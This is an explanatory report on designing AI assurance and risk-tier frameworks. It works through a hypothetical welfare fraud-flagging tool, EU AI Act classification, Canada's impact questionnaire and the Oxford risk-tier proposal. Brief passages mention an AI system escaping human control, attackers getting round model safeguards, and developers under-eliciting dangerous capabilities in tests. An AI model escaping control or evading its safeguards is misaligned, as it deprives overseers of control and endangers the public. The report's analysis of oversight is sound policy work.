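# Design principles for AI assurance and risk-scoring frameworks

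## What an assurance framework does and what a risk score measures

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence about an AI system, or about the organisation behind it, so that others can justifiably rely on a claim about it. An assurance framework sets rules for what evidence an assessor must collect, how the assessor judges it and what decision follows. Many frameworks also produce a risk score, a number or grade meant to express how much harm a system could do and how likely that harm is. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which added roughly £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024.

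Most people who rely on the results had no part in producing them. Regulators use them to check compliance, and buyers use them to choose between products. LOTI's *How to assure trustworthy AI in local government*, a guide for London councils, adds a council's own staff and the public, whose confidence and consent the council needs. Investors and insurers also have an interest.

Three design principles affect whether these readers can trust an assessment. Evidence requirements should rise with risk, so that a system that could do serious harm needs more and stronger evidence than a harmless one. The rule for combining scores should be cautious, so that a good result in one area cannot hide a serious weakness in another. Whoever runs the framework should also publish its inputs and weights (how much each component counts), so that an outsider can redo the assessment. The *Risk-Based AI Assurance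 Framework* (2026), a scoring scheme from the University of Regina in Canada, includes all three principles.

### Claims, evidence and levels of assurance

A hypothetical welfare department handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. It wants to buy a tool that reads every claim and flags the suspicious ones for investigation. The tool would flag 5,000 claims a year, 1,000 of them fraudulent and 4,000 honest. The department can suspend a claimant's payments while it investigates.

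Assurance always concerns a claim, which here means a statement that somebody wants others to believe. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary that three international standards bodies share, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. The claim must be a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property, with limits on the property's value, the uncertainty, the period and the conditions. "The tool is fair" does not qualify. A supplier could instead claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that for twelve months after approval, while the benefit rules stay the same, the tool will flag at most 5 in every 100 honest benefit claims.

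Evidence is the data that supports the claim, such as results from tests, inspections or simulations. For example, the supplier might run the tool on 10,000 old cases that investigators have already settled. An argument has to connect those results to the claim by explaining why old cases are a fair guide to new ones. If the department has changed its benefit rules since those cases were settled, the argument fails even if the test data is flawless.

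An assurance level describes how thoroughly an assessor has checked a claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out material deception by the company. The levels do not measure the system's safety. An assessor could spend months inside the welfare department and conclude with great confidence that the tool is dangerous. ISO/IEC/IEEE similarly distinguish their "integrity levels", which express confidence that a system meets a claim, from the likelihood that it does.

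### Assurance and audit

Writers on AI disagree about how assurance differs from an audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows its distinction from business accounting, where an audit verifies a firm's records and assurance also examines the processes that produce them. In the paper, an AI audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find failures to comply. Assurance also covers the process of building the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims to help the builders improve it. The paper treats an audit as one large part of assurance and acknowledges that earlier authors used "audit" for much of what it calls assurance.

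Others draw the line between audit and assurance elsewhere, or barely draw one. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, allows an audit to cover performance, process or both, but reserves the word for independent evaluations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine governance records, interview staff and monitor systems as they change, which Kim and colleagues would count as assurance. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI, 2021) complained that people use "audit" loosely to mean both comparing a system with an existing standard and asking an open-ended question about how it works.

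Buyers of these services share the confusion. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) reports a survey of 1,347 British business leaders and managers in which only half said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation MITRE, drew on about 50 documents and often found that definitions clashed or were missing. A report's title is therefore a poor guide to its contents. An "audit" of the welfare tool might cover only its error rates, or it might also cover how the supplier chose its data and whether caseworkers can overrule a flag.

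### Risk before and after safeguards

Most AI frameworks treat risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it this way (European Commission, *Article 3*). A frequent, minor harm can therefore carry a similar risk to a rare, severe one.

Those numbers are often judgements. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) presents BenchRisk, a method for scoring the ways a benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) can fail. Its assessors score likelihood using the available evidence and their professional experience, not statistical estimation. BenchRisk starts every failure at a likelihood of 1.0, the worst case, and lowers it only where the benchmark's authors have acted to prevent the failure.

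BenchRisk's starting point is close to what risk managers call inherent risk, the risk before safeguards. Residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose the welfare department suspended payments on every flag. Each year 4,000 honest claimants, about 4 in every 100, would temporarily lose their income. If a caseworker reviewed each flag first and cleared three-quarters of those claimants, the number would fall to 1,000, or about 1 in 100, though each suspension would do as much harm as before. The lower figure assumes that caseworkers catch three errors in four, and that assumption needs its own evidence. If tired staff approved suspensions whenever the tool raised a flag, the residual risk would stay close to the inherent risk.

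No safeguard reduces risk to zero. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore treats risk as acceptable if the known residual risks, together with the risk of having misunderstood them, fall within the organisation's policies and risk tolerance. For government use of AI, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, makes a related distinction between intrinsic risk, which no design can remove, and risk that better design can reduce. Domain experts can then consider whether a use is worth pursuing at all while engineers work on making it safer.

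Many frameworks sort systems into risk tiers based on how much harm a system could do and how likely that harm is. The tier determines which obligations apply. According to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, spam filters and customer-service chatbots face minimal or no rules under the AI Act.

### Why multiplying ratings can mislead

A framework that rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 4 has to combine the two ratings, and whether multiplying them gives a meaningful result depends on the kind of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, differences are also meaningful. On a ratio scale, such as weight, money or probability, ratios are too. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal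 Scales*, points out that multiplication is undefined for ordinal ratings, because the numbers only stand in for labels like "high" and "moderate".

The welfare tool harms the 4,000 honest claimants it flags. All of them have to send in their documents again, which costs each person perhaps £30 in time and fees. Of these, 1,000 also wrongly lose their payments for a while, which costs them perhaps £600 each.

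| Failure | Likelihood rating | Severity rating | Product | People affected | Loss per person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra paperwork | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4,000 | £30 | £120,000 |
| Wrongful suspension | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1,000 | £600 | £600,000 |

Multiplying the ratings makes paperwork the bigger problem, even though wrongful suspension is five times worse in money terms. The error comes mainly from the severity ratings, because wrongful suspension is rated 4 and paperwork 2, while the real loss is twenty times as large. The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If the framework numbered its four severity levels 1, 2, 5 and 10 instead, the levels would stay in the same order, but wrongful suspension would score 10 and paperwork would still score 6.

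Established standards can produce the same reversal. Krisper repeats an example built on a US military risk matrix, a grid that assigns a grade to each combination of frequency class and severity class. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix grades the first leak medium and the second high. Yet the first loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

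Similar formulas appear in AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI provider that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score between 1 and 64. The reviewers could not tell how the provider arrived at the component scores, and they gave it 0 per cent for defining its method precisely. Including observability also creates a problem that Krisper describes in an older engineering method. A hazard that is easy to detect gets a much lower score, even though the hazard has not changed.

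Krisper concludes that organisations should drop risk matrices and estimate real quantities, with ranges for the uncertainty. This is good advice where the quantities exist, but they often don't for a new AI system. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues for ordinal scales for this reason, citing work on cyber and operational risk in which ranked categories gave reproducible priorities despite scarce data. Ordinal ratings can rank two failures when one rates higher on both likelihood and severity, whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. If one failure is more likely and the other more severe, the ranking depends on how much extra likelihood outweighs a given difference in severity, which the ratings don't measure.

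### Reliability and validity

A score can be unreliable, invalid or both. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent assessments of the same thing give the same result. (This differs from the engineering sense, in which a reliable system is one that works consistently.) Validity is the degree to which the score measures what its makers say it measures.

Suppose a framework scores the welfare tool by counting how many of ten required documents the supplier has on file. Any two assessors will count the same number, so the score is highly reliable. But if the framework's owner presents it as a measure of harm to claimants, it has almost no validity, since a supplier can hold all ten documents while its tool flags thousands of honest people. Estimates can also be valid on average but unreliable. Suppose five experts estimate how many honest claimants will wrongly lose payments,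 their answers are 400, 700, 1,000, 1,300 and 1,600, and the average of 1,000 is exactly right. A department that hires only one of them gets a figure that depends mostly on which expert it hired.

Validity also depends on how people use a number. The tool flags about 4 per cent of honest claims, which is within the supplier's limit of 5 per cent. That figure of 4 per cent is accurate, but a caseworker who reads it as the chance that a flag is mistaken will be badly misled, because four out of five people the tool flags have done nothing wrong.

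In 2018 Austria's employment office introduced a formula that rated jobseekers' chances of finding work from factors such as age, gender, disability and education, with weights derived from historical data. The formula always gives the same result for the same inputs, but Krisper notes that its weights carried society's bias and that women scored lower than men. Such a score may be a reasonably accurate forecast of how employers will behave but a poor measure of what a person can do.

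Brundage and colleagues want audits to use procedures that others can reproduce, and tests that capture the intended concept and hold up under real conditions. Publishing inputs and weights helps mainly with reproducibility. An outsider who repeats a calculation and gets the same answer has confirmed the arithmetic but learned little about whether the inputs were the right things to measure.

### The welfare tool in four steps

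This kind of framework takes the department through four steps, beginning with classification. The department puts the tool in the highest of three tiers because wrongful suspension can leave a household without rent money and would affect many people. It should base the tier on inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards are counted. If it counted the caseworker review at this stage, it would require less evidence because of a safeguard that nobody had tested.

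The system's tier determines what evidence the department requires. For a low-tier system, the supplier's own test summary might be enough. For this one, the department asks an outside assessor to test error rates on settled cases, inspect the records of each software version and check whether caseworkers understand the reasons the tool gives for a flag.

Next the assessor combines the findings. Suppose the tool scores 0.9 out of 1 for error testing, 0.8 for record-keeping and 0.4 for its explanations. If the framework requires 0.6 for approval, the final decision depends entirely on how it combines these scores. The tool passes if the framework uses the average, 0.7, but fails if it uses the lowest score, 0.4. The low score for explanations matters in practice because caseworkers who cannot understand a flag cannot be expected to clear three-quarters of the mistaken ones.

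Real frameworks do not always follow this order. The framework published by Kim and colleagues starts with the people responsible for a system rather than with a risk tier. The assessor interviews them, collects data, code and documents, and rates both process and outcomes at each stage of the system's life on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". A grading rule then turns the ratings into one of four overall grades, the lowest of which is for cases where the assessor did not get enough access to judge. Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven people who had managed, built or used it. None of the seven was interviewed as a representative of the people seeking housing, although the framework lists affected communities among those an assessor should interview. An assessor who made the same omission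 with the welfare tool would interview caseworkers but no claimants.

The decision is also valid only for a limited time. The supplier's claim covered twelve months under unchanged benefit rules, and a software update or a new kind of benefit could invalidate it sooner. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically once a key assumption no longer holds.

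## How AI systems are sorted into risk tiers

The welfare department put its fraud tool in the highest of three tiers, but staff elsewhere might have chosen the middle tier based on the same facts. Regulators and researchers have tried to make the choice more consistent. The EU publishes a list of high-risk uses, and Canada scores answers to a questionnaire. For the most advanced AI models, an Oxford research initiative proposes tiers based on how much harm a model would probably cause or, where nobody can estimate that, on what it can do.

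### Listed uses in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine practices that the law bans as unacceptable, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but carry extensive duties. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules, and the law sets no rules for the rest.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain two ways an AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act. The first is to be a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, or a safety component of such a product. The second is to have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes only specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration,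 and justice and elections. Classification depends on the purpose that the provider (the company that supplies the system) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

A companion chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), includes an example almost identical to the welfare tool, in which a system flags benefit applications that show signs of fraud for a case handler to investigate. The draft rates the system high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The case handler's review does not lower the tier, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

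Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
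- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

A provider that meets one of these conditions does not have to estimate how much harm the system could do. But no system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate a person's finances, reliability, behaviour or similar traits. The welfare tool profiles every claimant, so its supplier could not exempt it.

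Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must write down their reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule them, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

A list is quick to apply and gives the same answer in every member state, and providers don't have to estimate probabilities that nobody knows. But it ignores scale and quality. A tool that screens 100 benefit claims a year is in the same tier as one that screens 100,000, and a tool that wrongly flags one honest claimant in a thousand is in the same tier as one that flags one in ten. *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) similarly criticises the Act for sorting systems by broad areas of application, with no clear method for assessing risk in a concrete situation. It proposes building realistic scenarios of harm instead, using a method adapted from climate-risk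 research. Lists also go out of date, because a harmful new use stays outside Annex III until the Commission formally adds it.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which set out how providers can comply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one of the standards, on quality management.

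The amending law also narrowed the product route by counting an AI system as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A feature that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer qualifies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and the demands on high-risk systems still excessive. Providers gain more from staying just outside the high-risk tier when its demands are heavier.

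### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. They fill it in at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publish the final result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risk. Questions carry different weights depending on how much risk they add or remove. The table shows the maximum score for each area beside invented scores for the welfare tool.

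| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Welfare tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **98** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 55 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

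The raw impact score is the sum of the risk points. The tool deducts 15 per cent from it if the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The maximum mitigation score is 77, so a department needs at least 62 points to get the deduction. The welfare department has exactly 62, so its impact score falls from 98 to 83.3, or from 58 to 49 per cent of the maximum of 169.

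The percentage determines the impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) gives the number of experts who must review a system at each level.

| Level | Score | Impact | Minimum number of expert reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to none | 0 |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | 1 |
| III | 51–75% | High | 1 |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | 2 |

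The deduction moves the welfare tool from Level III to Level II, but with one fewer mitigation point it would have stayed at Level III. The deduction changes the level only for systems slightly above a boundary. A raw score of up to about 29 per cent can drop to Level I, up to about 59 per cent to Level II, and up to about 88 per cent to Level III. A system with the maximum raw score would fall to 85 per cent and remain at Level IV.

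Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system's level determines which further duties apply. From Level II upwards, the department must publish the peer review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes live. Higher levels also require more human involvement, and reviewers of Level III and IV systems should expect to see contingency plans. Where the level calls for notice, the department must tell people before the decision, through every service channel, that an automated system will make all or part of it. Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

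Level I requirements are much lighter. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, published by Employment and Social Development Canada and based on an earlier version of the questionnaire, lists them in full. The department needed no peer review, notice, staff training or special approval to operate the system, which could make decisions without direct human involvement. The main requirement specific to Level I was to publish a general explanation of how the system works and what people can do if they disagree.

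That assessment concerned a model for sorting a backlog of employment-insurance recalculations, about 300,000 of which arise each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise a person's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officers can then concentrate on the cases where the benefit would change, while the department closes the rest. The project received 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, too few to lower its risk score, and was rated Level I.

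Questions about data contributed 18 of the 30 points, including four for using personal information and four for connecting to other computer systems. The department predicted "little to no impact" on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, and each of those answers added one point. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high.

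Some of these answers are open to challenge. The department acknowledged that, at worst, the model could mark a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more, leaving them underpaid unless they asked about their file or a random check caught the error. The European Commission, by contrast, describes people who depend on public benefits as typically vulnerable in their dealings with the authorities. Its draft also treats assessing the level of a benefit as assessing eligibility, so the same model would probably be high-risk in Europe.

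A questionnaire can cover factors that a list of uses leaves out, such as whether a decision is reversible and how long its effects last, and the arithmetic is easy to repeat. But many of the inputs are a department's predictions about its own project, and ignorance can make a project look safer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but not for risk questions. A department that has never studied how long wrongful suspensions last would score lower than one that has found they last for months. BenchRisk avoids this problem by using worst-case assumptions until someone shows otherwise.

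Departments have also struggled to tell when they have done enough. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians that people looked for an acceptable standard to meet, but that nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca).

### Estimated harm and capability

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss risk tiers for the most advanced AI systems, which can have thousands of uses. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) set out the results in *Risk Tiers*. They prefer to define tiers by the probability and severity of harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. For example, a 1 per cent chance of a serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable. Each tier would have its own response, from extra safeguards to a halt in development.

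Such estimates are more realistic for some harms than for others. The memo describes cyberattacks as a good candidate, because organisations already record incidents and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. Damage from an AI system that escapes human control and harm to fundamental rights are much harder to quantify. For these, the memo recommends that experts write a detailed scenario of a harmful outcome, make its full occurrence the top tier and assign partial versions to lower tiers.

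When even scenarios are impossible to construct, a framework can base its tiers on capability instead. A tester might measure how much more a model helps people make a dangerous biological agent than an internet search does. Most AI companies already rely on tests like this because they are fairly simple to run and don't require forecasting what criminals will do. But a test only measures what the testers managed to get out of a model, and someone with better tools or more patience may get more. It also doesn't measure how many people want to misuse the model or whether they could get past its safeguards.

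Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify a system repeatedly because its capabilities change. Developers would first classify it before training, based on the planned computing power, data and design, and then again during and after training. They would also reassess a released model if a skilled new group of attackers appeared or somebody found a new way around its safeguards. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider of a benefits tool must decide the tool's tier before it goes on sale, and the tier changes only if the tool's purpose or the law changes.

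Estimates of harm are uncertain, so the memo adds a safety buffer to each boundary. Suppose the welfare department reserves its top tier for tools that would wrongly suspend more than 4,300 people a year without caseworker review. The estimate for its tool is 4,000, based on a test that included 9,800 honest claims. Sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 3,600 to 4,400. A buffer of 400 lowers the start of the top tier to 3,900, so the tool falls inside it. Buffers also give suppliers a reason to produce better evidence. If the supplier tested four times as many claims and got the same result, the sampling error would halve. The buffer could then shrink to 200, and the tool would fall below the new boundary of 4,100.

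Quantified tiers make the amount of risk explicit, unlike a list or a points total. They also require the most work, and choosing a tier already requires some of the evidence that the tier is supposed to call for. Someone also has to decide how much harm is tolerable. For advanced AI, companies currently make most of that decision, although Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public should make it.

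### Near-identical systems in different tiers

Any boundary between risk tiers separates some systems that are almost the same. The European Commission gives the example of two chatbots that help a case handler decide on healthcare or care benefits. The one that supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, qualifies for the exemption, while the one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk. This distinction is sound because a legal answer can decide the outcome and an age usually cannot. But a chatbot can do both in the same conversation, and if applicants must be over 65 to receive a benefit, their age may decide the case.

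Form-checking software raises a similar problem. A system that returns incomplete forms could count as performing a narrow procedural task, while one that spots irregularities in benefit claims is high-risk. A claim without an employer's name might be incomplete or suspicious. Either system would make the claimant send more paperwork and wait, but only the second would flag the claim as suspicious.

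A system's risk tier can also depend on the type of institution it serves. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud, with no such exception for benefit fraud. Two similar models could therefore be treated differently because one detects fraud against a bank and the other against a welfare program. This difference may be justified, since losing a benefit can be more serious than having a card payment blocked, but that depends on the person and the payment.

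In Canada's tool, Level I ends at 25 per cent and Level II begins at 26, so the level of a project that scores 43 out of 169 points, or 25.4 per cent, depends on how the tool rounds. Moving from Level I to Level II introduces a minimum of one outside reviewer, and moving from Level II to Level III leaves that minimum unchanged. In the EU, a provider of a high-risk system takes on the full set of duties, while one that uses the exemption only has to document and register its decision.

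Adding more tiers would make each step smaller but create more boundaries to argue over. A buffer only moves the boundary, but it makes errors less dangerous because most borderline systems then receive too much scrutiny instead of too little.

### Aiming just below a boundary

A developer can often get a lower tier by changing the description of a system without changing the system. The European guidelines cover several ways of doing this. A supplier might split the welfare tool into three modules that respectively extract data, calculate a score and sort the queue, and claim that each performs a minor task. The European Commission would assess all three together if their combined output influences decisions about individuals. A supplier also cannot lower the tier just by adding a person to the process.

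These rules depend on someone noticing a wrong assessment, because the provider assesses the system first and authorities may never examine the result. The public database helps because a buyer can look up an exempt system and ask the supplier to justify the exemption.

Canada's questionnaire leaves more room for small adjustments. Suppose a project has 45 points, or 27 per cent, which puts it at Level II. If its manager chooses milder answers to three questions, each worth one point less, the total falls to 42, just under 25 per cent, and the project drops to Level I. None of the three answers has to be an obvious lie, because one manager may honestly expect a "moderate" effect where another expects "little to no impact".

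Peer reviewers are supposed to catch departments that understate their risks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells reviewers to first check the answers and confirm the impact level, and to pause the review if they find discrepancies until the department has dealt with them. However, Level I projects need no peer review, so a department that understates its risks enough to reach Level I avoids this check. The main remaining protection is publication, which lets anyone read the answers and object. An outside check of a random sample of Level I assessments would be a more dependable deterrent.

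Capability tests have a similar weakness. If a company makes only a half-hearted attempt to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, the model will score low and may be placed in a low tier. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most powerful systems, where competition is fiercest and the risks are greatest. They think outside auditors and government mandates would help but not solve the problem.

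### Models with no fixed use

Assigning risk tiers from a list of uses works badly for a general-purpose model, which can write a poem, summarise a medical file or pick out suspicious benefit claims. Under the European Commission's draft, the tier of such a system depends on how the provider presents it. If the provider advertises it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are treated as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The whole system then counts as high-risk. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

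Responsibility can also pass to the customer. Suppose the welfare department buys a general office assistant whose provider has clearly ruled out its use for decisions about benefits, and then sets it up to flag suspicious claims. Because this changes the system's purpose, the department may have to take on the provider's duties. This puts responsibility on the organisation that created the risk, but it may know very little about how the model was built.

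The Canadian assessment avoids part of the difficulty because it rates projects rather than models. A department that used the same model to translate letters and to flag fraud could give the two projects different levels. But it would still have to judge a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

Capability tiers suit general-purpose models best, since a model that can help somebody build a weapon is dangerous however it is marketed. The European Parliament explains that the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. However, capability tiers reveal little about the risks of everyday uses. A welfare tool can cut off someone's income by mistake without having any dangerous abilities. A general-purpose model therefore needs one classification for its capabilities and another for each serious use.

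### Whether safeguards should lower a system's tier

The case for counting safeguards is that people are exposed to residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A scheme that ignored safeguards would treat careful and careless suppliers alike, and neither could reach a lower tier by improving its safeguards.

In their memo, Caputo and colleagues describe a system that rewards safeguards. A regulator sets an acceptable level of risk, and each company chooses the cheapest combination of measures that achieves it, with reports or outside audits to confirm the result. Companies would then have a reason to invent cheaper or more effective safeguards. Alternatively, the regulator could require particular measures in each tier, regardless of cost. The memo suggests that this may be preferable while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance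 cost against safety.

The argument against counting safeguards is that they are usually untested when the department chooses a tier. If the department moved the tool to the middle tier because caseworkers review its flags, it might never run the test that would show caseworkers approving almost every flag. Safeguards can also weaken later, as when a department cuts staff and each caseworker has twice as many flags to review. Attackers can remove the safeguards on advanced models, so the Oxford memo accepts that some extremely capable systems may belong in the unacceptable tier regardless of their safeguards.

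Canada's 15 per cent deduction is a compromise, but it has little connection with how well a particular safeguard works. The deduction would be the same whether caseworker review prevented 75 per cent of wrongful suspensions or almost none. A department can also reach 62 mitigation points through good record-keeping and privacy measures that do nothing for people who wrongly lose their income.

The mitigation deduction can move a project to a lower level that no longer requires a safeguard that helped earn the deduction. A project with 49 risk points, or 29 per cent, would normally be at Level II. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 41.65, just under 25 per cent, which puts it at Level I. In the version of the questionnaire that Employment and Social Development Canada used, a department earned two mitigation points for letting staff override the system, yet systems at Level I could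 make decisions without direct human involvement.

The EU treats human review more strictly, which is better for this purpose. A provider can cite a caseworker's involvement only to show that the system's own task is minor, not to excuse a system that makes important recommendations. This also helps to separate design choices that reduce a tool's power to do harm, such as limiting it to putting claims in date order, from safeguards that leave that power unchanged, such as relying on caseworkers to correct a tool that labels people as suspects.

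The welfare department can give safeguards credit without reducing the scrutiny they receive if it ignores them when choosing the tier and counts them only when deciding whether to approve the tool. The assessor would test the caseworker review on real flags, and the review would count towards approval only if it worked. However, a supplier with excellent safeguards would still have to pay for a demanding first assessment, which could deter small companies. The department could reduce that burden at renewal by accepting a year of records on how often caseworkers overturned mistaken flags in place of some of the original tests.

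## Why evidence requirements rise with risk, and how older sectors set them

Canada and the EU both impose stricter requirements on riskier AI systems. The argument for this is that a mistaken approval does more harm when the stakes are higher, more evidence makes mistaken approvals rarer, and evidence is expensive to gather. If all three are true, an assessor should check a tool that can stop someone's income more thoroughly than one that sorts holiday requests.

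NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) reports that respondents to its consultation on AI accountability generally wanted obligations to rise with risk. NTIA agreed, because tiers keep expectations in proportion to a system's risks and capabilities. However, many respondents were software companies, which save money if most of their products are placed in a low tier.

### When more evidence pays for itself

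Suppose a regulator that relies on a short review has a 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous system by mistake. A full assessment would cut the chance to 2 per cent and cost $600,000. It would therefore save, on average, 8 per cent of the cost of a mistaken approval, so it pays for itself only if that cost exceeds $7.5 million ($600,000 ÷ 0.08). The assessment would save an average of $80,000 if a mistaken approval cost $1 million, and $8 million if it cost $100 million.

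The first checks usually find more than later ones, so it helps to split the assessment into stages.

| Stage | Extra cost | Chance of mistaken approval afterwards | Pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short review | – | 10% | – |
| Outside testing | $100,000 | 5% | $2 million |
| Inspection of the developer | $500,000 | 2% | $16.7 million |

If a mistake would cost $10 million, buying both stages of evidence for $600,000 is better than buying neither, because it saves $800,000 on average. But outside testing alone costs $100,000 and saves $500,000 on average, which leaves the regulator $200,000 better off than buying both. The economic case for tiers is that the two thresholds in the last column divide systems into three groups that need different amounts of evidence.

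The main risk for the welfare department is approving the fraud tool on the assumption that caseworkers catch three errors in four when they actually approve every flag. An extra 3,000 honest claimants a year would then lose about £600 each, or £1.8 million in total. Cutting the chance of that mistake from 10 to 2 per cent is worth up to £144,000. But if the tool would prevent £100,000 of fraud a month, delaying it for a three-month assessment would cost the department £300,000, on top of the assessor's fee.

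This arithmetic assumes that one person bears all the losses. Often the supplier pays for the evidence and claimants suffer from the mistakes, so a supplier left to itself will buy too little evidence, which is a reason for a regulator or buyer to set the requirement. Average losses are also a poor guide to disasters that nobody could reverse or compensate for, and a regulator may reasonably demand more evidence for those than the arithmetic would justify.

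The premise that more evidence makes mistakes rarer is the most open to doubt, because it holds only if dangerous systems are more likely than safe ones to fail the check. Suppose 10 of every 100 systems submitted are dangerous. If a test catches eight of them, the regulator approves only two. If the regulator instead requires a signed ethics policy, all 100 suppliers will produce one, and the regulator will approve all ten dangerous systems, even if it requires longer policies.

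### What rises in older sectors

Older sectors have had decades to decide what to require at higher levels, and their requirements differ. The table also includes a newer scheme that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted for AI.

| Scheme | Levels | What determines the level | What rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aviation software) | E to A | Worst effect of a software fault | Number of objectives, rigour of tests, independence |
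| IEC 61508 (industrial safety) | 1 to 4 | Risk reduction needed | Reliability target, rigour of methods, independence |
| Common Criteria (IT security) | 1 to 7 | Choice of supplier, buyer or regulator | Access to the design, rigour, strength of simulated attacks |
| Accounting standards | Limited, reasonable | Law or the client's needs | Kind and amount of checking |
| FDA draft (AI in drug regulation) | Low to high | Model's influence and cost of a wrong decision | Strictness of criteria, detail of documentation |

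#### Aviation software

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard completed in 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. The standard divides software into levels, each with a list of objectives, such as showing that the finished program meets its requirements. The EU's aviation regulator tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level (EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*). Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, gives these totals of objectives for each level.

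| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
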